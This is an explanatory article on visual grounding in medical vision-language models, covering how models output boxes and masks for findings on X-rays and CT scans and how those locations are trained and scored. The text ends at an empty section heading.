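# Visual grounding in medical vision-language models: can they find what they answer about, and does it matter?

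## What does it mean for a model to ground a medical answer in an image?

A vision-language model (VLM), which some papers call a multimodal large language model, takes images and text as input and produces text. In medical visual question answering (medical VQA), a VLM answers a written question about a medical image, such as a chest X-ray. Visual grounding means linking words to the part of the image they refer to. Medical VLMs often answer correctly about an organ or a lesion that they cannot mark on the image, and researchers disagree about how much this matters.

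Suppose an X-ray shows one nodule, in the patient's left lung. *Approach to Reviewing X-ray Imaging* (Burbridge, 2017) defines a nodule as an opacity (a whiter area on the image) less than 3 cm across. The user asks, "Is there a nodule in the left lung?" and the model correctly answers "yes". When the user asks where, the model returns a bounding box, which is a rectangle given by the coordinates of two opposite corners. The image is 1,000 pixels wide, and the nodule lies between 640 and 690 pixels from the left edge. The model's box runs from 310 to 360 pixels and encloses healthy tissue in the right lung.

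Real models make the same kind of error as the one in this invented case. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Frontier Vision-Language Models for Trustworthy Medical VQA*, asked five models to draw a box around a small lung cancer on a CT scan. Four missed it completely, placing their boxes in unrelated tissue or the wrong lung.

### From pixels to an answer

How worrying the misplaced box is depends on where the "yes" came from, and understanding that requires a rough idea of how a VLM works. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each into a list of numbers that describes what is there. The projector converts those lists into the format that the language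 model uses for tokens, which are words and word fragments. The language model receives the converted lists, called image tokens, along with the tokens of the question. It uses both to calculate which token is most likely to come next, writes that token, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

A nodule may occupy only a small part of the input. An X-ray scaled to 448 by 448 pixels and cut into squares 14 pixels wide gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. If the image covers 40 cm of the patient, a 2 cm nodule is about 22 pixels wide and touches four to nine patches.

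This procedure does not require the model to locate anything in the image before it answers. The model answers "yes" if that word has the highest probability, and the wording of the question, the model's medical knowledge and any part of the image can all raise that probability.

### Three things called grounding

Researchers use "grounding" to mean a location the model states, the image patches its internal layers give weight to, or how much its answer depends on a region of the image. These are different properties, so a test of one does not measure the others.

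In *VividMed* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2024), grounding an answer means stating the location it refers to in the image. The model picks out phrases in its own response, such as "right lower lobe", and maps each to a box or a mask (a pixel-by-pixel outline). Researchers test a stated location by comparing it with a region that an expert drew, usually using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together.

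Researchers can measure grounding from a model's internal attention, without asking the model for a box. When a language model processes a token, it gives different weights to the earlier tokens, and the weights on the image tokens form a map over the image. In *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) take the weights from the last token of the input text to every image patch and measure how well they line up with the annotated region.

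To test whether an answer causally depends on an image, researchers change the image and check whether the answer changes. Zafar and colleagues count a model as "visually reliant" if its prediction changes when they remove the image or make it uninformative. This tests reliance on the image as a whole, so a model could pass without using the finding it was asked about. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*. They start with yes/no questions about findings that experts have boxed, and keep those that the model answers correctly. They then use an image-editing model to remove the finding from the boxed region, and keep the question only if the answer flips. Finally, they edit everything outside the box, and keep the question only if the answer stays the same. For the remaining questions,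 this is good evidence that the answer depends on the boxed region.

In the opening case, the model states the wrong location, which leaves the other two properties open. The model's attention may fall heavily on the nodule in the left lung, and painting the nodule out might turn "yes" into "no". If so, the model used the right evidence and misreported where it was. Or painting the nodule out might change nothing. Zafar and colleagues point out that a model can learn that certain phrasings are almost always followed by "yes" in chest X-ray data, without ever locating a finding. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) reports something close to this. Models gave the same answers to identical questions about different images, and supported those answers with contradictory descriptions of what the images showed. A third possibility is that the answer depends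 on the image, but on some cue outside the nodule.

The mismatch runs the other way too. A model could write "yes" because of the phrasing and then, when asked, box the nodule perfectly.

Xiong and colleagues measured how far the three differ. They took the questions that had passed all their filters, so that the region each answer depended on was known, and asked six open models to point to their evidence. Across three chest X-ray data sets, the average IoU between the stated box and that region was between 2% and 8%. The best of the purely attention-based maps scored between 7% and 16%. The measure may partly explain these low scores, since a map that marks only the decisive edge of a large annotated box would also score low. Even so, a stated box with an IoU this low is a poor guide to what the model used.

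### Knowing what to look for

A wrong box also doesn't show which of two kinds of grounding failed. Liu, Yu and colleagues separate semantic grounding, which is connecting a medical term to what it refers to and what to look for, from visual grounding, which is finding it in the image. In their example, a model asked "What diseases are included in the image?" must connect each disease to its visual signs before it can search for any of them. In the opening case, the model may not have learned what a nodule looks like on an X-ray well enough to find one, and may have boxed a blood vessel seen end-on, which also makes a small round opacity. Or it may have learned what a nodule looks like and still failed to find this one.

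VGMED, a set of about 28,000 questions built with three doctors, tests whether a model can find the relevant part of an image, as separately as possible from whether it has the medical knowledge to interpret it. Each question is tied to a region already annotated in an earlier data set. The questions ask about the presence or identity of a particular organ or lesion, or about a visible property such as its size or shape, so they require less diagnostic knowledge. The separation can't be perfect, because a model that has never learned what a spleen looks like on CT will fail to find one, and this lack of knowledge will count as a visual failure.

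### Left and right

Radiologists view a frontal chest X-ray as if they were facing the patient, so the patient's left lung appears on the right side of the image. CT slices follow the same convention. "Left lung" always means the patient's left, but box coordinates are usually measured from the left edge of the image. To box the left lung correctly, a model has to translate the patient's left into the image's right.

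The box in the opening case shows what happens otherwise. Flip a 1,000-pixel image and the nodule at 640 to 690 lands at 310 to 360, which is exactly where the model put it. A human reader might guess at a simple left-right confusion. The overlap with the true region is zero all the same, as it would be for a box drawn at random in the wrong lung. (Human readers need a safeguard here as well: Burbridge tells students to check that the R or L marker on the image agrees with the anatomy, for instance that the left ventricle is in the left side of the chest.)

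Questions about left and right also show how medical knowledge can override the image. *Your other Left!* (Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues, 2025) randomly rotated and flipped abdominal CT slices and asked models whether one structure lay to the left or right of, above or below, another. The prompt told the models to go by the image and not by anatomy. On the left/right questions, GPT-4o's answers matched the image 50.6% of the time, which is chance, and matched normal anatomy 75.7% of the time. When Wolf and colleagues marked the structures with letters and removed the anatomical names from the question ("Is the letter A below the letter B?"), accuracy rose above 85%. GPT-4o could therefore compare two positions, but it tended to answer from normal anatomy when the question named the structures. A second model, Pixtral, showed a weaker form of the same pattern, and the other two gave no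 clear evidence of it. All four models are now old, and their scores don't indicate how current ones perform. But the experiment shows why a correct "left" or "right" on an ordinary scan is weak evidence of grounding, since a model could give the same answer from normal anatomy alone.

### VQA-RAD and SLAKE

Much of the research on medical VQA uses two small data sets. The older is VQA-RAD, which Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*. It has 315 images, each from a different patient: 107 chest X-rays, 104 head scans and 104 abdominal CTs. Fifteen clinical trainees wrote the 3,515 questions, phrasing them as they would to a colleague. VQA-RAD has no boxes or masks, so researchers can use it to score a model's answers but not the locations it gives.

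Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2021) built *SLAKE* to fill that gap. It has 642 images (282 CTs, 181 MRIs and 179 chest X-rays) and 14,028 question-answer pairs in English and Chinese. Physicians outlined 39 organs and 12 diseases on the images, and the data set includes both masks and bounding boxes, so many experiments on grounding use it.

Even in SLAKE, many questions have no location to find. Of the 2,070 test questions, 393 are about the type of scan or its plane, which a model can identify from the overall look of the image. The questions also use left and right inconsistently. One asks whether the image contains the "left lung", meaning the patient's left, and another asks about "the rightmost organ in this picture", meaning the viewer's right.

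Both data sets divide questions into closed-ended and open-ended. Closed-ended questions have a yes/no or one-word answer, or a short list of options, and are scored by accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. A program can get many of them right by guessing. Among the questions that VQA-RAD's trainees wrote freely, the answer is "yes" to 405 and "no" to 406, so a program that always answers "yes" gets about half of these right.

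Open-ended questions take free-text answers, and the usual score is recall, which is roughly how much of the reference answer appears in the model's answer. Scoring rules can disagree about the same answer. Suppose the question is "Which lobe is the lesion in?", the reference answer is "right upper lobe" and the model writes "right lung". Lau and colleagues, who marked answers by hand, would give half a point. Chen and colleagues use an automatic rule that passes a short answer if it contains at least half the words of the reference, allowing for synonyms. "Right lung" has one word of the three, so it fails unless "lung" counts as a synonym. "Left upper lobe" has two of the three and would pass on word count despite naming the wrong side, so the rule also penalises contradictions between left and right. Chen and colleagues call the result a heuristic score and have not validated it against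 human judgement.

Neither score takes any account of a box. The "yes" in the opening case earns full marks.

### Two readings of the bottleneck claim

Liu, Yu and colleagues argue that as medical models gain more biomedical knowledge, visual grounding "may emerge as the primary bottleneck". Chen and colleagues called grounding quality "a primary trustworthiness bottleneck" in the first version of their paper, from May 2026. Calling grounding a bottleneck can mean two different things.

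Grounding can mean that a model's answer depends on finding the relevant region, so that poor localisation causes wrong answers. A model that cannot find the nodule, for example, is answering at least partly without the visual evidence. If this is right, giving the model the true region from the annotations should improve its accuracy. Chen and colleagues ran a test of this kind for both versions of their paper, with a largely different set of models the second time, and reached opposite conclusions.

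The claim can also mean that nobody can check an answer that comes without a correct location, even when the answer is right. In the opening case, a radiologist who looks inside the box sees clear lung. She can tell this "yes" from a false alarm only by reading the whole X-ray again, which is presumably the work the model was meant to save. Luo and colleagues have this in mind when they write that grounded reports allow "straightforward verification against harmful hallucinations". In the July 2026 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues treat the box as an "evidence channel" separate from the answer and ask for evaluations that score both. On this reading, better boxes would be worth having even if accuracy stayed the same.

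The readings also require different senses of grounding. The first requires causal dependence, because better localisation can improve an answer only if the answer depends on what the model has located. The second requires only that the stated location be correct. Even if the model wrote "yes" because of the question's phrasing and drew the box afterwards, a radiologist can look inside the box and see a nodule. The radiologist then knows that this answer is right, but not whether the model used the nodule, and so not whether its next "yes" deserves any more trust.

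## How does a vision-language model turn a question into a location?

A VLM's language model produces tokens, so developers either have it write out, as tokens, the four numbers that define a box or attach a second component that marks the region. Most systems follow one of four designs, which differ in what the model has to learn and in whether the location can influence the answer.

### Coordinates written as text

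In the simplest design, the user asks for a box and the model writes one, with no change to the model itself. In *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, the revised version of their paper, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) address the model as an "expert radiologist AI", give it the image's width and height in pixels, and ask for a box around the object in the question, in the form [x1, y1, x2, y2]. The first two numbers are the top-left corner and the last two are the bottom-right. A short program searches the reply for four numbers in that form. If it finds none, it records [0, 0, 0, 0], a box with no area. For the nodule in the opening case, a correct reply might be [640, 300, 690, 350].

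Many models write scaled coordinates instead of pixel coordinates, so the same numbers describe the same relative position on an image of any size. A common rule is to divide each horizontal position by the image's width, multiply by 1,000 and round, and to do the same for vertical positions using the height. On a radiograph 2,500 pixels wide, an edge at pixel 1,600 becomes 640. Other models scale to 999 or to 1, and a program that assumes the wrong scale will misplace a correct box.

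Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen data set, can teach a model to keep to one format. In one example from *MedGround* (2026), the request is to locate infection throughout the left lung, and the answer is {"bbox_2d": [535, 89, 883, 638]}. On the 1,000-point scale, this box lies in the right half of the image, where the patient's left lung should be.

The model writes these numbers one token at a time. The tokenizer used in *Hi-Token* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) splits a three-digit coordinate into three tokens, so the model writes 640 as 6, then 4, then 0. Once it has written the 6, the left edge must be between 600 and 699, and the model has not yet written anything about the right edge. The format allows it to later place the right edge to the left of the left edge.

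The order in which a model writes its answer and box also limits what we can learn about the answer from the box. A language model generates each token using only the tokens before it. If it writes "yes" and then a box, the box played no part in the "yes". If it writes the box first, it can use the box to answer, but may still ignore it. Chen and colleagues' two-step version, self-grounding, forces the model to use the box. A program crops the image to the predicted box, and the model answers from the crop.

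### Tokens that stand for positions

Developers can also add new tokens to the model's vocabulary, each standing for one position along the image's width or height. In *CoME-VL* (2026), a program scales each coordinate by that dimension, assigns it to one of a fixed number of bins, and replaces it with that bin's token. A box becomes six tokens: an opening marker, the four positions and a closing marker. To draw the box, the program converts the bins back to pixels and trims anything that falls outside the image.

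In *Scalable Training of Spatially Grounded 2D Vision–Language Models for Radiology*, Salcan, Ging and colleagues (2026) use 512 bins in one variant of RadGrounder, their model for CT and MRI slices. On a 1,024-pixel image each bin is two pixels wide, so rounding adds little error. RadGrounder writes the vertical coordinate first, the reverse of Chen and colleagues' order, and adds a token for one of 121 anatomical classes. It draws one box per class, so if a slice shows several lymph nodes, the box has to cover all of them and any healthy tissue between them.

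Using one token per position keeps the output short but makes the positions harder to learn. The tokens for 323 and 324 share no digits, and the training boxes are spread over 1,000 tokens, so the model rarely sees each one. Zhu, Lu and colleagues propose a compromise with 60 tokens, each specifying an axis, a decimal place and a digit. A box takes 12 of them. All horizontal coordinates from 470 to 479 share their first two tokens, so a training box with an edge at 473 also helps the model learn to write 478.

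All these formats produce a box one edge at a time. In *LocateAnything*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict the whole box in one step, which they call parallel box decoding. The model writes its output in blocks of six tokens, each containing the target's name, a box, a marker that the target is absent, or an end-of-output marker. In training, a program keeps the first token of each block and blanks out the rest, and the model fills in all the blanks together. To fill each blank, the model can use the other positions in the block and all earlier blocks, so each edge can depend on the other three, and a second box can depend on the first. The model also trains on the ordinary token-by-token version of the same answer.

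Predicting a box's edges together can go wrong when similar objects stand in a row, as ribs do. The model may split probability between two neighbours and output a coordinate between them. To catch this, LocateAnything discards the block and writes the box again token by token if the most probable coordinate has a probability below 0.7 and the five most probable ones span more than 80 points on the 1,000-point scale.

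In *LocAnyMed*, a different group (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted LocateAnything to medicine by fine-tuning it on 209,910 records from CT, ultrasound, X-ray and optical images such as colonoscopy frames. LocAnyMed can answer with one or more boxes, a single point or the word "none". The point records cover thin or tubular structures in CT, which a box fits badly. A quarter of the other records ask for something that isn't in the image, to teach the model to answer "none".

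LocAnyMed also changes the vision encoder. One step in each of the encoder's 27 layers calculates 1,152 numbers for every image patch. LocAnyMed calculates some of these numbers with weights shared by all images, and the rest with weights reserved for the image's modality (type of scan). The four sets of reserved weights start out identical and diverge during training. The user has to supply the modality label because the model doesn't detect it.

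One version of LocAnyMed writes a short rationale, a form of chain of thought, before the coordinates, so the rationale can influence the box. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote the 20,000 training rationales, each 20 to 45 words long. Whenever the target was present, GPT-5.5 received a crop of the true region. Training on these rationales therefore teaches LocAnyMed how to describe a target that has already been found. It is less clear whether the training also teaches it how to search for one.

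### A mask from a hidden state

Organs are rarely rectangular, so a box defined by four numbers can't follow their outlines. Luo and colleagues' model, VividMed, uses a second network to produce masks. This network is modelled on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general system that outlines whatever a user indicates with a click or a box.

VividMed's language model puts special markers around each phrase to be located, such as "right lower lobe". When it processes the closing marker, its last layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, which depends on the image, the phrase and the words before it. A small network converts the hidden state into the kind of prompt that a click would normally supply. The SAM-style decoder combines this prompt with its own encoding of the image and outputs the mask.

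VividMed generally uses masks for anatomy and boxes for abnormalities, because many abnormalities don't suit a traced outline. One phrase can refer to several abnormalities, as in "multiple lung nodules are observed", so the decoder has a fixed number of slots, each of which returns a box and the probability that it marks a real finding. During training, an algorithm pairs slots with annotated boxes to minimize the total mismatch, and the unpaired slots learn to return a low probability.

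The second variant of RadGrounder works similarly. When the model writes a token that closes a segmentation request, a small network turns that token's hidden state into 256 numbers, and a decoder uses them to draw one mask. Salcan and colleagues trained both variants on anatomical structures only, so neither learned to outline lesions.

This design ties each region to a particular phrase, so the reader knows which words the mask is meant to support. But the language model never receives the mask. VividMed writes "right lower lobe" before the decoder produces the mask, so a wrong mask would not change the phrase.

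### A separate detector

In the fourth design, a detector finds the region before the VLM answers. *Guiding Medical Vision-Language Models with Explicit Visual Prompts* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, MedVP. A language model first reads the question and lists the organs or diseases that might help to answer it. Grounding DINO, a detector that searches an image for whatever a text prompt describes, returns a box for each. A program then draws the regions onto the image as semi-transparent rectangles, ellipses or scribbles. Finally, the VLM uses the marked image to answer a reworded question, which begins with something like "Carefully observe the area in the red box".

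Grounding DINO was trained mainly on ordinary photographs and performs poorly on the specialised names of organs and lesions. Zhu, Qin and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on SLAKE's training images and on part of SA-Med2D, a larger collection that covers many types of medical image. *RoiMAM* (2026) avoids this fine-tuning by not using a detector. It computes a heatmap of the image for the full question, subtracts the heatmap for the question without its keywords, and draws red boxes around the regions that stand out.

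A detected region can also reach the VLM without being drawn on the image. *ReVA* (2026), a system for everyday photographs, extracts the image features inside each of up to 20 boxes and adds them to the input as extra tokens. The model also receives the whole image, so it still has the surroundings that a crop would remove.

*Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management* (2026) reverses the order. The VLM gives the pixel coordinates of a box, and MedSAM, a version of SAM for medical images, outlines the structure inside it and returns the result to the VLM. The prompt instructs the VLM not to "guess a generic central box", because MedSAM can compensate for a loose box but will outline the wrong thing if the box is in the wrong place, such as the wrong lung.

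In MedVP, the region can shape the answer because it comes first. But the detector finds the region, so a good box is no evidence that the VLM could have found the nodule itself. MedVP also leaves part of the semantic grounding to the language model, which lists the search terms from the question alone. It can take the target directly from "Is there a nodule in the left lung?", but for "What abnormality is seen?" it can only suggest organs and diseases that seem likely.

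### What the training loss measures

Training adjusts a model to reduce a loss, a number that is larger when the output is worse. For text, the usual loss is next-token cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the model gave the correct digit a probability of 0.1, the loss for that digit is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, regardless of which wrong digits received the other 0.9.

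For coordinates, this means that a small error and a large one can produce the same training loss. Suppose the nodule's left edge is at 640, and the model gets the other three edges right. Writing 641 and writing 540 each involve one wrong digit, so the loss is the same if the model gave the correct digit the same probability in both cases. But the box that starts at 641 has an IoU of 49/50 = 0.98 with the true box, and the one that starts at 540 has an IoU of 50/150 = 0.33. The mismatch can be larger with one token per position, because 641 and 140 are then each one wrong token, and a box that starts at 140 has an IoU of 0.09.

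The mismatch matters only when the model is uncertain, because a model that gave the correct tokens a probability of 1 would have both the lowest possible loss and a perfect overlap. A model can also learn indirectly that neighbouring numbers are similar. If experts placed the edges of similar-looking nodules at 638, 640 and 643, the model will tend to spread its probability over that range. But it needs many examples to learn this, and medical data sets have few.

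Several groups have built distance or overlap into the training, mostly for non-medical images. *PanoGrounder* (2025), which locates objects in 3D scenes, adds a penalty for each digit equal to the expected size of the error times the digit's place value. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 to a hundreds digit that is one too low, the penalty is 0.9 × 100 = 90. For the same mistake in the ones digit, the penalty is only 0.9. *R-VLM* (2025), which locates buttons and other elements on computer screens, trains on extra boxes alongside the true one and gives less weight to those that overlap it less. Zhu, Lu and colleagues add a second stage of training, in which the model proposes several boxes for the same request. A program scores each box by its IoU and by how close each coordinate is to the true one, and the training makes higher-scoring boxes more likely.

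*Jag* (2026) replaces coordinate tokens with a regression head, a small added network that takes the model's hidden state as input and outputs four continuous numbers. Its loss combines the sum of the four coordinate errors with a term based on generalised IoU. Ordinary IoU is zero for every box that misses the target, so it can't distinguish a near miss from a distant one. Generalised IoU starts with ordinary IoU and subtracts the share of the smallest rectangle enclosing both boxes that neither box fills. In the opening case, the misplaced box runs from 310 to 360 and the nodule from 640 to 690. If the two have the same top and bottom edges, the enclosing rectangle is 380 pixels wide and 280 of those are empty, so the score is −280/380, or about −0.74. If the misplaced box were moved sideways until it just touched the nodule's edge, the score would be 0.

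Medical systems use different losses to train localisation. VividMed trains its boxes with coordinate errors and generalised IoU. It trains its masks with Dice loss, which measures overlap, and focal loss, which gives more weight to pixels the model classifies poorly. RadGrounder's mask variant adds Dice and focal loss to its text loss. Its box variant and LocAnyMed use only token cross-entropy. When LocAnyMed writes a rationale, every token counts equally in the average, so a 30-word rationale contributes far more to the loss than the four coordinates.

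### A nodule inside one patch

A better loss can't restore detail that never reached the language model. *RadSight* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reduces every chest X-ray to 448 by 448 pixels. If the original is 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and spans 40 cm of the patient, a nodule 10 pixels wide, or about 4 mm, shrinks to between 4 and 5 pixels. If the encoder uses 14-pixel patches, the reduced image gives a 32 by 32 grid, and each patch covers 32 by 32 pixels of the original. In about half of its possible positions, the nodule falls entirely inside one patch and fills roughly a tenth of its area.

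If the model can identify only which patch contains the nodule, the best it can do is box the whole patch, which gives an IoU of about 100/1,024, or 0.1. To do better, it has to recover the nodule's position within the patch from the list of numbers that describes the patch. Finer coordinates wouldn't help, since even RadGrounder's 512 bins divide each patch into 16 steps in each direction. Encoding the image at full size would help, but at 14 pixels per patch the model would have to process more than 5,000 patches instead of 1,024.

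Beyond size, the LocAnyMed paper lists low contrast, weak boundaries and large variations in scale and appearance as difficulties. A hazy opacity may fade into normal lung over many pixels, so two experts can reasonably draw different boxes, and the model learns from whichever one is in the data set. Modalities also form images differently. CT maps how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays and ultrasound records echoes, so what a model has learned about how a kidney looks on one may not apply to the other.

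Medical models also have far fewer annotated regions to learn from. LocateAnything's training data has 785 million boxes, while LocAnyMed's has roughly 210,000 records. Researchers can label organs automatically with TotalSegmentator, a program that outlines more than a hundred structures on CT. Salcan and colleagues used it to label about 236,000 slices. Disease labels are harder to get. To build training data for VividMed, Luo and colleagues used a language model to tag about 435,000 phrases that referred to anatomy or findings in a large collection of chest X-ray reports. Their detection and segmentation models could supply only about 33,000 boxes and masks for these phrases. Those labels are themselves predictions, so VividMed may have learned some of the labelling models' mistakes.

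### Adding anatomical hints

With so few examples, it may help to tell a model where to look. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Enhancing Medical Visual Grounding via Knowledge-guided Spatial Prompts*. Their model, KnowMVG, takes a chest X-ray and its report, picks out the diagnostic phrases and draws a box on the image for each. Like VividMed, KnowMVG passes a token's hidden state to a decoder. Gao and colleagues examined the decoder's attention and concluded that a hidden state alone carries too little information about position.

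KnowMVG adds two kinds of hint. The first comes from medical knowledge. A program extracts medical terms from the training texts and looks up location facts about them in the Unified Medical Language System, a large database of medical concepts. It links the terms and facts in a graph and turns each into a list of numbers that also reflects its neighbours in the graph. For a new image and report, KnowMVG selects the facts whose lists are most similar to the VLM's output and passes them to the decoder as extra prompts. This keeps the VLM's input short because the facts are not added to it as text.

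The second kind comes from the image. KnowMVG predicts a rough box from the hidden state and a rough mask with a SAM decoder whose weights stay fixed. The final decoder uses both, balanced by a learned weight.

The location facts are the same for every patient, so they can steer the decoder towards the lungs when the phrase is "pneumonia", but they can't show which part of this patient's lungs is affected. A decoder that relies heavily on typical locations might also miss a finding in an unusual place, much as GPT-4o tended to answer from normal anatomy when Wolf and colleagues showed it flipped and rotated scans. The rough box and mask depend on the image, so they may correct for this, but only if they are roughly right.

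### From slices to 3D boxes

A CT scan is a stack of slices, and many models process them one at a time. On a single slice, a small round spot could be a nodule or a blood vessel passing through. A radiologist can tell them apart by scrolling to the neighbouring slices, where a vessel continues and a nodule ends. A model given only one slice can't do this. Working slice by slice also splits up the structures a model is trained to locate. LocAnyMed's training data has a separate box for every connected piece of a structure on each slice, so one lesion becomes a series of targets, and a curved loop of bowel can appear as two unrelated pieces.

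VividMed accepts a scan's whole stack of slices. Its patches have depth as well as height and width, and each can span 1 to 16 slices, depending on how many the scan has. This variable depth avoids resampling every scan to the same number of slices, which can blend the contents of neighbouring slices.

RadSight writes 3D boxes. It has one encoder for flat images and another for CT volumes, and both feed the same language model. A 3D box has six coordinates instead of four, (x1, y1, z1, x2, y2, z2), where z is the position in the CT stack. RadSight scales all six to between 0 and 1 and writes them as ordinary text, so it needs no special decoder. It learns them with the same token loss as its answers, so the problem with near and distant misses also applies to depth.

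Before encoding, a program resamples each scan to slices 5 mm thick with pixels 1 mm wide, crops it around the anatomy and pads it to 96 slices of 256 by 384 pixels. Suppose a kidney runs from slice 24 to slice 48, from pixel 128 to 192 vertically and from pixel 96 to 154 horizontally. Its box is (0.25, 0.50, 0.25, 0.40, 0.75, 0.50). These numbers refer to the processed volume, so software has to undo the padding, cropping and resampling to mark the kidney on the original scan.

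The processing also determines which lesions RadSight can learn to find. Its 3D training boxes cover 49 types of organ but only liver, kidney and pancreatic lesions. For each of these three lesion types, the program keeps at most the three largest lesions in a scan. It discards any smaller than 10 voxels (3D pixels), which at this resolution is the volume of a sphere about 4.6 mm across.

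## How is a predicted location scored?

A localisation score can depend more on the size of the targets and how a program parses the model's reply than on the choice of formula.

### Measuring overlap

Suppose an expert draws a 40 × 40 pixel box around a lesion, and the model's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 40 = 1,200 pixels and together cover 1,600 + 1,600 − 1,200 = 2,000, so the IoU (shared area divided by combined area) is 0.60. If the model's box is also 10 pixels too low, the shared area falls to 900, the combined area rises to 2,300, and the IoU is 0.39.

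The Dice coefficient, which Chen and colleagues use alongside IoU, divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas. That sum counts the shared area twice, while the union used in IoU counts it once, so Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). An IoU of 0.5 corresponds to a Dice of 0.67, so a Dice score from one paper looks better than an equally good IoU from another.

| Predicted box | IoU | Dice | IoU at least 0.5? |
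|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 40 lesion, box 10 pixels off sideways | 0.60 | 0.75 | yes |
| 40 × 40 lesion, box 10 pixels off sideways and 10 down | 0.39 | 0.56 | no |
| 40 × 40 lesion, 200 × 200 box around it | 0.04 | 0.08 | no |
| 400 × 400 organ, box 10 pixels off sideways | 0.95 | 0.98 | yes |

The same 10-pixel error lowers the lesion's score by 0.40 and the organ's by 0.05. A model will therefore score higher on a test set made up mostly of organs than on one made up of lesions, even if it misplaces both by the same distance. To account for this, Chen and colleagues sort their targets into four groups by area and average the scores within each group.

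In a CT volume, IoU compares volumes instead of areas, so errors in depth also lower the score. A predicted cube 40 voxels wide that is off by 10 voxels in all three directions shares 27,000 voxels with the true cube, out of 101,000 in the two combined, for an IoU of 0.27. The same error on a flat image scored 0.39, so 3D and 2D scores are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues report the two separately for RadSight.

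The same formulas apply to masks, with area measured by counting the pixels inside each outline. Mask and box scores can differ because a box around a round lesion also includes healthy tissue in its four corners, about a fifth of the box's area. If the lesion is a disc 40 pixels across and the prediction has the same shape and size but is shifted 10 pixels sideways, the IoU is 0.60 for the boxes and 0.52 for the masks.

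### One number for a whole test set

Mean IoU is the average IoU of all the predictions. Acc@0.5 is the share of predictions with an IoU of at least 0.5. If one model scores 0.45 on every image and another scores 0.90 on half the images and 0 on the rest, both have a mean IoU of 0.45, but the first has an Acc@0.5 of 0% and the second has 50%. The difference matters to a doctor because the first model is roughly right on every image, while the second is very accurate on half of them and misses the target completely on the rest.

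The choice of threshold can also change which model scores higher. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced Bio-VQA, a benchmark of biology images that includes the task of drawing a box around the animal in a wildlife photograph. Of the 18 open models tested, LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna reached an IoU of 0.5 in 88.5% of cases, compared with 83.2% for InternVL3-38B. At a threshold of 0.75 the order reversed, with LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna at 44.4% and InternVL3-38B at 67.5%. LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna usually found the animal but drew looser boxes.

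### Several targets, or none

If an X-ray shows several nodules, a program must match the predicted boxes to the nodules before it can score them. For RadSight, Liu and colleagues calculate the IoU of every predicted box with every true box and match them, starting with the highest overlap. Each box can have only one match, and a match counts only if its IoU is at least 0.3. Precision is the share of predicted boxes with a match, recall is the share of true boxes with a match, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

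Suppose the X-ray shows nodules A and B, the model draws three boxes, and the IoU threshold for a match is 0.3. The first box overlaps A with an IoU of 0.7, the second overlaps B with 0.45, and the third also overlaps A, with 0.6. A is already matched to the first box, so the third is a false positive. Two of the three boxes match and both nodules are found, so precision is 0.67, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. If the threshold is raised to 0.5, the second box no longer matches B, and F1 drops to 0.4.

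(Pairing the highest overlaps first can waste a box when two lesions lie close together. If one box straddles A and B with IoUs of 0.45 and 0.40, and another overlaps only A with 0.35, the first box takes A and the second has nothing left to match. The opposite pairing would have matched both.)

Wang and colleagues report LocAnyMed's F1 at IoU thresholds of 0.50 and 0.95, along with a mean. The 0.95 threshold is hard to meet for small targets. A 40-pixel box passes if it is one pixel off sideways (IoU = 39/41 = 0.951) but fails at two pixels, while a 400-pixel organ box can be 10 pixels off and still pass. On held-out images from the same sources as its training data, LocAnyMed's F1 falls from 85.6% at 0.50 to 37.4% at 0.95. Few people could place the edge of a lesion to within a pixel, so a low score at 0.95 is a weak criticism when the lesions are small.

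Mean IoU also needs a rule for images with several targets, and RadSight's is generous. An image with one true box always contributes its IoU, even if that is 0, but an image with several contributes only the matched pairs. Missed lesions in those images therefore drop out, and no value below 0.3 enters the average from them. For example, if a model misses the only lesion in one scan and finds one of three in another, with an IoU of 0.6, the mean under this rule is (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.30. Counting every missed lesion as 0 would give 0.6/4 = 0.15. RadSight's mean IoU on images with several lesions means little without precision, recall and F1, which do penalise misses.

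RadGrounder needs no matching, because the reference and the prediction each have only one box per class. This gives odd scores when the targets are far apart. Suppose two lymph nodes, each 20 pixels wide, sit at opposite ends of a strip 100 pixels long. The reference box covers the whole strip, so a predicted box that fits one node perfectly scores 0.2, while one that covers the whole strip scores 1, even though most of the strip is healthy tissue.

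When the target isn't in the image, there is no true box, so the usual formula gives 0 if the model draws a box and 0/0 if it correctly draws none. Researchers must either leave such questions out or count a correct "none" as a success. If they count it and a quarter of the targets are absent, as in LocAnyMed's box-training data, a model that always answers "none" will be right a quarter of the time without locating anything. If they leave the questions out, they can't measure how often a model boxes something that isn't there. Chen and colleagues generated their location requests ("Locate the liver") from objects already annotated in SLAKE, so their test does not measure whether a model would box a lesion in a healthy patient.

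### Scoring the label, or only a point

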